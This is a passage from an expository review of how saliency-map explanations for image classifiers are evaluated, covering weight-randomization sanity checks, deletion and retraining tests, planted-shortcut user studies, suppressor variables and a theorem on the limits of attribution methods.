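An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no training data and no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the saliency maps and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants.

Adebayo and colleagues explain part of the resemblance with a very small network that slides a single 3-by-3 filter with weights w across the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is Σ a(i+k, j+l) × w(k, l), summed over the nine positions around the pixel, where a is 1 where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a patch of even brightness, the nine values of a are all 1 or all 0, so every pixel in the patch gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient differs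 from its surroundings. This also happens with random weights, so a network that has learned nothing can still produce a map that outlines the objects in the picture. They suspect that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the map look more like the image. The background pixels of an MNIST image have the value 0, so gradient × input scores them 0 whatever the network does. Only the digit's strokes can get nonzero scores, so the map shows a digit even if the gradient is pure noise.

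People who look at a photograph of a bird usually expect the network to have used the bird, and the sharpest edges in the photograph often belong to it. A map that only traces edges can therefore seem to confirm their expectation, because it picks out the beak and wing, the features they would have named themselves. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias. The problem remains even when a method passes the scrambling test. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that scrambling the network makes such a method's map resemble the output of a noisy edge detector rather than complete noise.

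### Does failing the test condemn a method?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argue that the result of testing a saliency method on a scrambled network depends on the task as well as on the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network also responds to the digit, since there is nothing else to respond to, so the two maps may look alike even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the weights. ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object, may cause the same problem.

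In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the images look like and what the trained network learns. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the trained and random networks' maps over tasks: Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(T = t | X = x). Here S(x; M) is the map of image x for network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and Pr(T = t | X = x) is the probability that an image like x comes from task t. If Λ is clearly different from zero, the map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues in effect included only natural tasks in this sum, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason for that restriction.

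Yona and Greenfeld invented tasks for which a trained network should respond to something a random network would not single out. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, some images had a rectangle or an empty circle next to the digit, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. They also pasted pairs of small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group, which it did correctly about 77% of the time.

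Guided backpropagation did well on all of these. For the pair of photographs, its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its maps for a random network and for one without the extra training covered both pictures. The plain gradient gave the same result. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the scrambling test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other, and that when done properly it may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. Their evidence is a set of example maps that differ visibly. These show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but not how often it does.

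This partly defends the method, but it is little help to someone looking at a map of an ordinary photograph. If an untrained network would have produced nearly the same map, the map is no evidence of what training did, whether the fault lies with the method or the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a mathematical analysis by Nie and colleagues (2018), which found that, under certain conditions, guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image and does not change when the weights are random.

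Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test scrambles layers from the top down, which leaves the lower layers intact for most of the experiment. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the lower layers and g for the scrambled ones above them. If a pixel does not affect φ, it cannot affect the output, whatever g is, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after scrambling. When they kept the lower layers of the VGG-16 network and scrambled everything above layer 12, the maps still gave low scores to the surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course, while the flagstick, the ball and the outline of a fish remained visible.

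Strong signals also tend to stay strong when weights are scrambled. Binder and colleagues consider a unit that adds up its inputs with random weights. If one group of inputs is at least ten times as large as another group of the same number, they calculate that the weaker group has no more than about a 3% chance of contributing more. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer and add it back in afterwards. When the researchers scrambled one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores, and the map barely changed. A faithful map should change little when the network's function has barely changed.

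These arguments are convincing for partly scrambled networks, but they don't cover the last step of the cascade, when every layer is random and no learned φ is left to preserve. Guided backpropagation maps still showed the bird at that step. Yona and Greenfeld explain that result better, arguing that even a random network responds to the only object in view.

Binder and colleagues also object that a method can pass the test by producing noise. Many versions of the test compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. One of its factors is (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance (how far they vary together) and C is a small constant. With both variances at 1 and C at 0.01 (invented values), a covariance of 0.5 makes this factor about 0.50, and a covariance of 0 makes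 it about 0.005. A method that returned fresh static every time would have a covariance near 0, so it would get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks are very noisy, which may be part of why they do so well on the test. In Adebayo and colleagues' ImageNet results, Grad-CAM's maps were among the least changed when measured by SSIM, alongside those of the two methods that failed, so its pass depends on the choice of measure.

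Binder and colleagues accept that scrambling a network should change its maps, but they want researchers to use the test only to check whether scrambling has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Several of them invented layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which ranks poorly on this test, so they had a stake in the question, but their mathematical points don't depend on it.

### Repairs to the test

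Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with a "smooth" version, which computes maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and compares the averages, so that random speckle cancels out. This version also scrambles the network from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse than before, as Binder and colleagues' argument implies. But the correction was small. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

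Their "efficient" version skips the intermediate steps and compares the entropy of the two maps instead of comparing them pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy rises as the scores spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy, q = (ξ(random network) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original). A random network has learned nothing to explain, so Hedström and colleagues expect its map to be more disordered and q to be positive. For example, if 90% of the original map's pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, while the random network's pixels spread evenly over four bins, the entropies are 0.33 and 1.39 and q is about 3.3.

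Hedström and colleagues applied this to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently the best, and none of the maps reached the entropy of random scores, even with a fully random network. They conclude that all ten underperform in absolute terms. The new measure has its own limitation, because a histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If scrambling moved every bright pixel from the dog to the lawn and changed nothing else, q would be 0, the same as for an unchanged map.

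People still run the original test and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, presents an image classifier called HiT and scrambles it layer by layer. The maps before and after have little in common, and the paper infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The maps may well be faithful, but low similarity can't show it. A method that computed the gradient map and then turned it upside down would pass whenever the gradient passes, because flipping both maps leaves the rank correlation between them unchanged. Yet it would nearly always point to the wrong pixels.

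So passing the test shows that a map depends in some way on the weights. It doesn't show that the network relied on the bright pixels, or that a reader is right to call them a muzzle.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Deletion tests come closer to that question because they change the picture and leave the trained network intact. A program replaces pixels with a neutral colour in batches, starting with the highest-scored, and records the network's output after each batch. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly, or hardly at all if the program starts with the lowest-scored pixels instead.

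The numbers in the example below are invented. A network gives a probability of 0.90 that a photograph shows a dog. A program then deletes the photograph's pixels in three separate runs, using the order from map A, the order from map B and a random order.

| Pixels deleted | Map A | Map B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
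| 15% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Researchers often reduce such a curve to one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a single image it equals (f(x⁰) − f(x¹) + f(x⁰) − f(x²) + … + f(x⁰) − f(xᴸ)) / (L + 1), where f(xᵏ) is the output after k steps and L is the number of steps. They then average it over many images. For map A, the drops of 0.30, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.75 add up to 2.30, which divided by 5 gives 0.46. Map B gets 0.30 and the random order about 0.20, so both maps beat chance and map A scores higher. But a researcher who stopped after the first step would get 0.15 for map A, 0.025 for map B and 0.05 for the random order, and would report that map B is worse than chance.

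The random column also shows the problem that worried Sundararajan and colleagues. Most of the pixels in that column could be lawn, yet deleting a fifth of them still lowers the network's score by 0.40. Nobody can tell from the curve how much of that drop comes from losing evidence about the dog and how much comes from the unfamiliar, speckled picture. Binder and colleagues note that scrambling tests produce implausible networks, much as deletion tests produce implausible images.

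Binder and colleagues tried a gentler replacement, filling the holes with patches from a blurred copy of the same photograph, which removes texture but roughly keeps the colours. Elisha and colleagues used black pixels, then repeated their comparison with blur, random noise and other fillings, and saw the same trends each time. This is some evidence that their results don't depend on the colour of the holes, but it doesn't show that the network responds to any of these altered pictures as it would to a real photograph without the dog's muzzle.

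### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy in 2019, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a map for every image in the training set, delete the highest-scored pixels from each, and train a new network with the same structure on the damaged images. Images with holes therefore no longer differ from the network's training data. If the new network still does much worse than the original, the deleted pixels must have contained information about the classes that the rest of the picture could not replace. For comparison, the researchers also delete pixels at random.

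Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better than the random ranking. Only certain methods that combine many noisy maps of the same image beat it. This result seems to suggest that the popular methods' maps are worthless.

ROAR doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it tests a retrained network rather than the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognised dogs by their muzzles, and the map correctly highlighted them. With the muzzles deleted, the new network can learn to use ears and tails, and its accuracy may hardly drop, so the faithful map would score badly. Scattered random holes might reduce accuracy more, since they damage the muzzle, ears and tail a little at once. The shape of a hole can also reveal the class. If a map closely traces the dog's outline, deleting the bright pixels leaves a dog-shaped gap that the new network can learn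 to recognise.

ROAR measures whether a method finds information that is not available elsewhere in the images, which is related to faithfulness but not the same. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) add in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that ROAR can assess a method as a whole but not an individual map. It also takes a great deal of computing, because new networks must be trained after each round of deletion.

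### When the scores disagree

Tomsett and colleagues examined scores that apply to single maps. They checked whether the scores were consistent, as psychologists do with a questionnaire before trusting it to measure anything. A score must be consistent to measure the right thing well, but consistency doesn't guarantee that it does.

They trained a classifier to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They computed maps with four attribution methods and an edge detector, and scored them with AOPC in both directions and with a measure called faithfulness. To calculate faithfulness, they replaced one pixel at a time, restoring each before replacing the next, and correlated the pixels' scores with the resulting changes in output. They used two kinds of replacement, the average colour of the dataset and random colours.

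To see whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image, they calculated Krippendorff's α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance, in which case the ranking on one image doesn't help predict the ranking on the next. They also checked whether different scores agreed about maps from the same method.

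The scores were sensitive to details such as the replacement colour, often varied widely between images, and could be statistically unreliable for individual maps. Tomsett and colleagues also concluded that the scores they examined were not measuring the same underlying property. This is unsurprising for AOPC and the one-pixel measure, because deleting either of two pixels that carry the same evidence changes nothing, while deleting both may change a great deal. The study covers only one small network, but its finding about individual maps is important because a doctor or an engineer usually has just one map to interpret, and can't judge whether it is right from a good average over 10,000 images.

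The scrambling and deletion tests also give conflicting results. Binder and colleagues compared them on three networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation did poorly when they scrambled the weights, as in the original study. But when they blurred the 30 highest-scored regions of each photograph one after another, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

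Binder and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the tests to noise in gradients, which helps in the scrambling test and hurts in the deletion test. That is plausible, but outlines may also contribute. On a photograph of one centred object, a map that traces the object makes the program blur the object first, and the network's output falls because most trained networks depend on the object somehow. A map could therefore do well at deletion while revealing little about this network. One could check by running the deletion test on an edge detector's output for the same photographs and seeing how far guided backpropagation beats the edge detector.

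Tomsett and colleagues doubt that researchers could avoid these disputes by using axioms, as Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. They give the example of a map that assigns the same score to every pixel, which satisfies several of the proposed axioms but is useless. Chaszczewicz argues that even an ideal score for maps would not be enough. People usually look at a map rather than at its score, so somebody would still have to show that they draw the right conclusions from it.

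Later work has not settled the matter. In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from a series of experiments that existing evaluations don't compare maps fairly or meaningfully, because each has its own implicit assumptions. They also find that maps provide too little information to explain a network's accuracy, the relationships between its classes or the effects of modifying an image. The first criticism agrees well with Tomsett and colleagues' results. The second partly reflects expecting too much of the maps, since a map for one class and one image was unlikely to show how a network's classes are related.

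In a proposal first published in November 2025, Elisha and colleagues want each map to come with the question it is meant to answer, and they offer four deletion scores for different questions. One score is for comparisons between two classes. For example, if the network's answer is "sports car" and the runner-up is "convertible", the researchers take a map of what favours "convertible" over "sports car" and black out the top 10% of its pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they record the probability of "sports car" minus that of "convertible", and the score is the area under this curve. If the map correctly marks the evidence for "convertible", blacking it out should keep the probability of "sports car" well above that of "convertible".

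However, the formula doesn't subtract the sports car's initial lead. If the probabilities start at 0.6 and 0.2, a map that highlights only irrelevant sky keeps the lead at 0.4 for as long as the program is blacking out only sky. A map that highlights parts of the car needed for both answers may lose that lead at once and score lower, even though the network uses those parts.

The ranking of methods can also change with the question. On photographs from the COCO collection, with the ResNet-50 network, integrated gradients did better than SHAP, a method based on Shapley's way of sharing credit, in an ordinary deletion test (18.22 against 20.19, where lower is better). SHAP did better in the comparison between two classes (16.10 against 13.48, where higher is better). Elisha and colleagues had adapted some of the methods to the new questions, which may partly explain the change. Even so, it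 is hard to tell from these figures which method is better overall.

One method, iterated integrated attributions, came first on all four new scores for every network in Elisha and colleagues' main results. Three of the four researchers had helped to invent it. It came only third on CDROP, an older score for comparisons between classes. Elisha and colleagues have technical objections to CDROP, such as its sensitivity to how many pixels a map leaves blank. But they also count the result against CDROP because the ranking doesn't fit the method's "focused and contrastive visual behavior". They are therefore using the maps' appearance to judge which score to trust, although researchers had turned to automatic scores because appearance had proved a poor guide.

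## Classifiers trained on a known shortcut

Disputes over these scores are hard to settle because nobody knows what an ordinary network relies on, so there is no right answer to compare a map with. An experimenter can supply one by training a network on data that contains a known shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about, such as a watermark on every photograph of a cat. The network will probably rely on the watermark, and the experimenter can confirm this by adding the watermark to photographs of dogs and seeing whether the network labels them as cats. The experimenter can then check whether a saliency map marks the watermark, and whether a person who reads the map works out that the network relies on it.

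### Wolves on snow

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced an attribution method called LIME. LIME hides random combinations of patches in a photograph, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from the patches left visible. The patches with the largest weights make up the map.

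The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier to find out whether such maps help people. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled 60 further photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. It got eight right and misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same photographs with LIME's maps and repeated the questions. After the students saw the maps, the number who trusted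 the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

At least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the shortcut found it on the second attempt. The experimenters knew this answer was right, whereas most readings of saliency maps have no such confirmation. But all the students answered first without maps and then with them, and no comparison group looked at the photographs again without maps. The classifier's two mistakes were also good clues, since 12 students found the shortcut without a map. Snow is also an especially easy shortcut to spot, because it fills a large part of the picture and everyone has a word for it, and these students had learned to expect faults of this kind. The answer "snow" was slightly too narrow, because the classifier also responded to other light backgrounds and might have misclassified a husky on pale sand.

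Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a similar husky and wolf experiment with a much better design. They asked 242 people to predict the classifier's answers instead of asking whether they trusted it. In each of three rounds, people studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. Six groups saw maps while studying, each from a different attribution method. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps that mark eye-catching parts of a photograph without using the classifier. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky did not help.

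In the third round, the group without maps predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, and the group with uninformative maps 61.4%. The Grad-CAM group reached 84.1%, the masking group 78.1%, and the group with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph, 78.0%. Over all three rounds, only these three methods beat having no maps by a statistically significant margin. This is good evidence that some maps can teach people a real rule, because people had to apply it to photographs they hadn't seen. The uninformative maps didn't help, so a coloured overlay alone doesn't explain the improvement.

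The same researchers then tried two kinds of fox that a standard ImageNet network often confuses, and none of the six methods helped. They suggest that maps show where the evidence is but not which of its features matter. With the wolves, the location is enough to reveal the reason, because the background contains only snow. The two foxes' faces look much alike, so a highlighted patch on one of them explains little about why the network chose one kind over the other.

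Colin and colleagues also found that a method's score on a deletion test did not predict how much its maps helped people. Some of the methods that scored best were among the least useful. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses a planted shortcut to check whether its own automatic tests pick out the methods that help with finding the fault.

### Picture or caption

A network's output can also depend on both a shortcut and the real object, and the reader then has to judge which matters more. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, created this situation with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had a word written at the bottom. They trained four networks on different versions of the photographs. In one version, the word always named the object correctly. In the others, a random word replaced the correct one with a probability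 of up to 100%.

The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to learn what it had relied on. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had used the picture. Accuracy stayed high for cabs in all four networks, but for cucumbers it depended on how often the captions had been wrong during training.

They then showed saliency maps from two of the networks, the one with perfect captions and the one with only random words, to 50 people recruited online. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two attribution methods (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task they looked at four photographs with their maps and rated, on ten-point scales, how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People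 were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever the maps from one method conveyed the right answer, the maps from the other did not.

Fifty people each did six tasks, which gives 300 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so the maps may have helped a little, but far less than in the wolf experiments.

The ground truth is less certain for the network with perfect captions. Its high accuracy without captions shows that the picture alone is enough, but the caption might still have had more influence when both were present, so people who thought the caption mattered more for cabs may not have been entirely wrong. The network trained on random words is a clearer test, because its captions carried no information about the class. People still saw no difference in importance between cab and caption on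 its maps. Part of the reason may be that letters have sharp edges, which tend to show up on saliency maps even when the network has learned nothing.

Kim and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. TCAV's numbers closely matched the ground truth, but the researchers compared them directly with the networks' behaviour rather than asking 50 people to interpret them. The experiment is therefore good evidence against these saliency maps as these readers used them, but weaker evidence that people would read TCAV correctly.

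### Shortcuts nobody has mentioned

People who inspect a network seldom know which shortcut to look for. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) began with a shortcut they knew. They pasted all their birds onto skies and all their dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network could distinguish empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

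The researchers compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marks only the background. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. When they weighted the ideal map by what each method had highlighted on the background alone, all 15 scored at least 0.78, and one of the two worst methods came first with 0.98. They conclude that the maps identify the background. That seems right for most methods, although the second comparison partly compares each method with its own output.

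Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the classifier's answers and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. For a sound classifier, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For one that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most testers said the second classifier's maps had not highlighted what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway, and Adebayo and colleagues stress that the testers did not clearly reject it. The drop from 4 to 2 for two of the three methods is substantial, but every tester also saw the classifier's answers, so the maps may not account for the whole drop. The testers did reject classifiers with other faults, such as wrongly labelled training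 data, but mostly because the classifiers' answers were wrong.

The follow-up is closer to the situation of a real inspector. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class. They checked each network by adding the feature to images that it had not assigned to that class:

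score = P(network now answers class j, given that it did not before),

where j is the class with the planted feature. If the tag turns 90 out of 100 such X-rays into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature.

For images with a tag, they compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, both for networks that relied on the tag and for networks that ignored it.

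| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it, but they also highlighted it in networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the difference between the two kinds of network nearly vanished, and the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more in the networks that ignored it. An inspector who already suspected the tag would have taken the maps as confirmation in both cases, and would have been wrong about the networks that ignored it. With the blurred background, the maps showed the networks' reliance on it poorly,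 even to researchers who knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues simulated an inspector who has no images with a tag by comparing the maps of spurious and normal networks on untagged images. If the maps look the same, an inspector can't use them to detect the shortcut. For guided backpropagation they did look alike on the hand X-rays, with a similarity of 0.75. For the other three methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. They nevertheless conclude that all the methods fail here. The low figures don't establish that conclusion, but it is reasonable, because noisy maps differ from each other anyway and an inspector usually has no normal network for comparison. Even someone who noticed a difference would still have to connect it with a tag that isn't in the picture.

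Google PAIR's watermark networks illustrate the same difficulty. When every cat in the training data had a watermark, the maps usually highlighted the corner where the watermark would be, even in some photographs without one. When only half of the cats had a watermark, the network mistook many cats without one for dogs, and very few of the maps for these mistakes highlighted the empty corner. Google PAIR concludes that maps are bad at showing what is missing. It adds in a note that some of these mistakes may have had nothing to do with the watermark, in which case not highlighting the corner was correct.

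Zhou and colleagues (2022) developed a way to control how much a network depends on a given feature, which let them compare attribution scores with known dependence more precisely. According to Adebayo and colleagues, they too found that the methods did not work for features that people cannot easily see. To create this kind of control, a researcher could, for example, shuffle the labels in a two-class set of animal photographs and then add a small mark that agrees with the new label 80% of the time. Nothing else in the pictures would predict the label, so if the network classified more than half of new photographs correctly, the accuracy above half would have to come from the mark. A map that gave most of its score to the animal would then be wrong, even if it looked sensible.

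The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. People who were not warned and saw SmoothGrad maps gave the sound classifier a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3. Those who saw only the classifier's answers gave both a 4. The maps may therefore have made people slightly more doubtful, but not enough to reject the faulty classifier. People who were warned and saw SmoothGrad maps also gave the faulty classifier a median of 3. Only those who were warned and shown TCAV results rejected it, with a median of 2, and TCAV requires somebody to name the suspected concept in advance.

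Together with Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf experiment, these results suggest that a map is most helpful when the shortcut occupies its own part of the image, the reader can recognise it, and the inspected images contain it. The wolf experiment met all three conditions.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found that maps sometimes improved people's performance but often made no difference or did harm. Citing Balayn and colleagues (2022), she warns that maps can bias people who misinterpret which features matter. Even a map that reveals a real shortcut could do harm if the reader then stopped looking for other faults. Planted-shortcut experiments usually can't detect this, because they plant one fault and count finding it as success. An experimenter could plant two, say an obvious watermark and a faint blur, and compare how often people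 find the blur with and without a map that highlights the watermark.

### A feature that matters to the model and says nothing about the target

A shortcut predicts the label in the training data, but a model can also depend on a feature that predicts nothing. A faithful saliency map of that model will mislead anyone who takes it as information about the world.

Suppose a post office weighs parcels in trays. Let z be the parcel's weight, which is the target, and d the tray's weight. The model receives x₁ = z + d, the reading on the scale, and x₂ = d, the tray's listed weight. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which gives z exactly. For a 1 kg parcel in a 3 kg tray, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 4 and −3, which add up to the output. Replacing x₂ with 0 changes the output from 1 to 4. All three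 methods mark x₂ as important, which is correct because the model subtracts it.

But if the clerks pick trays at random, a tray's weight is unrelated to the weight of the parcel in it. When z and d are independent and have equal variance, a linear prediction from x₁ alone accounts for half of the variation in z, one from x₂ alone accounts for none, and one from both accounts for all of it. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it helps only by removing irrelevant variation from another variable. Editing x₂ would confirm the reading that the model's output depends on x₂, but comparing tray and parcel weights would refute the reading that heavy trays are a sign of heavy parcels.

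Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use nearly the same example and argue that even the claim about what the model uses needs care. If a clerk moves the parcel to a tray that is 2 kg heavier, x₁ and x₂ both rise by 2 and the output doesn't change. The output changes only if someone edits the entry for x₂ without changing the scale reading. Whether the model "uses" the tray's weight therefore depends on which intervention is meant.

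Their medical example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to adjust for the difference. A doctor who sees age highlighted might wrongly conclude that older patients are at greater risk. The same problem can arise in hiring. If a test underrates one group of applicants, a model may use group membership to correct the scores. The map would highlight a protected attribute, and an auditor would have to find out whether the model was penalising the group or correcting the test's error.

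A deletion test wouldn't reveal any of this, since removing x₂ does make the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a different requirement, the statistical association property. With eⱼ as the score of feature xⱼ and y as the target, it requires that

eⱼ marks xⱼ as important ⟹ xⱼ and y are not statistically independent.

They report that many popular methods, including plain gradients, LIME and integrated gradients, lack this property. Their own Pattern approach has it in simple cases because it relates the output to each input separately. For example, across many parcels, the output of x₁ − x₂ rises and falls with x₁ but has no relation to x₂, so x₂ gets a score of zero.

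The need for this property seems hard to avoid when maps are used to draw conclusions about parcels, diseases or job applicants. Haufe and colleagues go too far, however, in maintaining that maps need it for nearly every purpose people have in mind, including finding faults in models. Someone who wants to know what happens if a clerk copies the wrong tray weight from the list needs a map that marks x₂, and Pattern's zero would be the wrong answer.

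### What "no better than guessing" means

Some maps can also be inadequate for answering questions about the model itself. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this in 2024 for attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two functions equal the sum of its scores for each function. The theorem also requires a rich enough class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

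The main idea already appears with a single input. Take the baseline x′ = 0, the actual input x = 2 and these two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = 1, and 4 − x after that.

Both f and g give 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input. There is only one feature, so a complete method must give it a score of 2 for both models. But a slight increase in x raises the output of f and lowers the output of g, and nobody can tell from the score which will happen.

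Now let T be any rule for answering "rises" or "falls" from the score, including rules that involve a coin toss. Given a score of 2, T answers "rises" with some probability p. It is right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities add up to 1 whatever the rule. In general, let H₁ be the set of models for which the true answer to a question is yes, and H₀ the set for which it is no. For the questions the theorem covers,

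min over H₁ of P(T = yes) + min over H₀ of P(T = no) ≤ 1.

The first term is the worst-case chance of recognising a yes, and the second is the worst-case chance of recognising a no. Ignoring the map and tossing a fair coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering yes gives 1 + 0. Both sums equal 1, so "no better than guessing" means a sum of at most 1.

Linearity extends the argument to many inputs. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then both integrated gradients and SHAP with a fixed baseline give input i the score gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ). For each input, two functions like f and g can therefore get the same score. The problem also occurs with large changes. A function that rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2 gets a score of zero there, just like a function that ignores x.

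Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, reasonably counts the theorem among the most serious criticisms of attribution methods. But the theorem is a worst-case result: some pair of possible models will defeat any rule for reading the scores. It does not rule out people doing better than chance with the networks engineers actually train. The networks in planted-shortcut experiments are a tiny and possibly unrepresentative part of the class of possible models. The theorem also does not apply to the three methods that helped Colin and colleagues' participants with the wolves, since none of them is complete, though that doesn't make those methods reliable.

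The theorem doesn't cover several kinds of question. Completeness guarantees an answer about the total difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. If we know that a model with one input is a straight line, we can rule out g, and a score of 2 over a distance of 2 gives a slope of 1. The plain gradient isn't complete, and in the example it is 1 for f and −1 for g, which answers the question about slight increases but doesn't help with larger changes. Anyone who can run the model can also try x = 2.1, where f gives 2.1 and g gives 1.9.

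### Asking a narrower question

This last option is the main reply to the theorem. Once people have said exactly what they want to know, they can often test it directly, without a general-purpose map. Oh reads Bilodeau and colleagues' results as showing that methods designed for a specific task can be much more reliable than general ones. To find out whether a watermark changes a classifier's answer from dog to cat, one can paste it onto 200 photographs of dogs and count the changed answers. A map could add little to this test, which is essentially the one Adebayo and colleagues used to establish their ground truth.

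However, this test only works if someone has thought of the watermark, and nobody can paste in every possible shortcut, let alone every combination. A saliency map might suggest what to test, as it did for the students who had missed the snow. The 2022 experiments give less reason to rely on maps for this, particularly when the shortcut is faint or absent from the images at hand, but a bad suggestion does little harm if someone tests it before acting on it.

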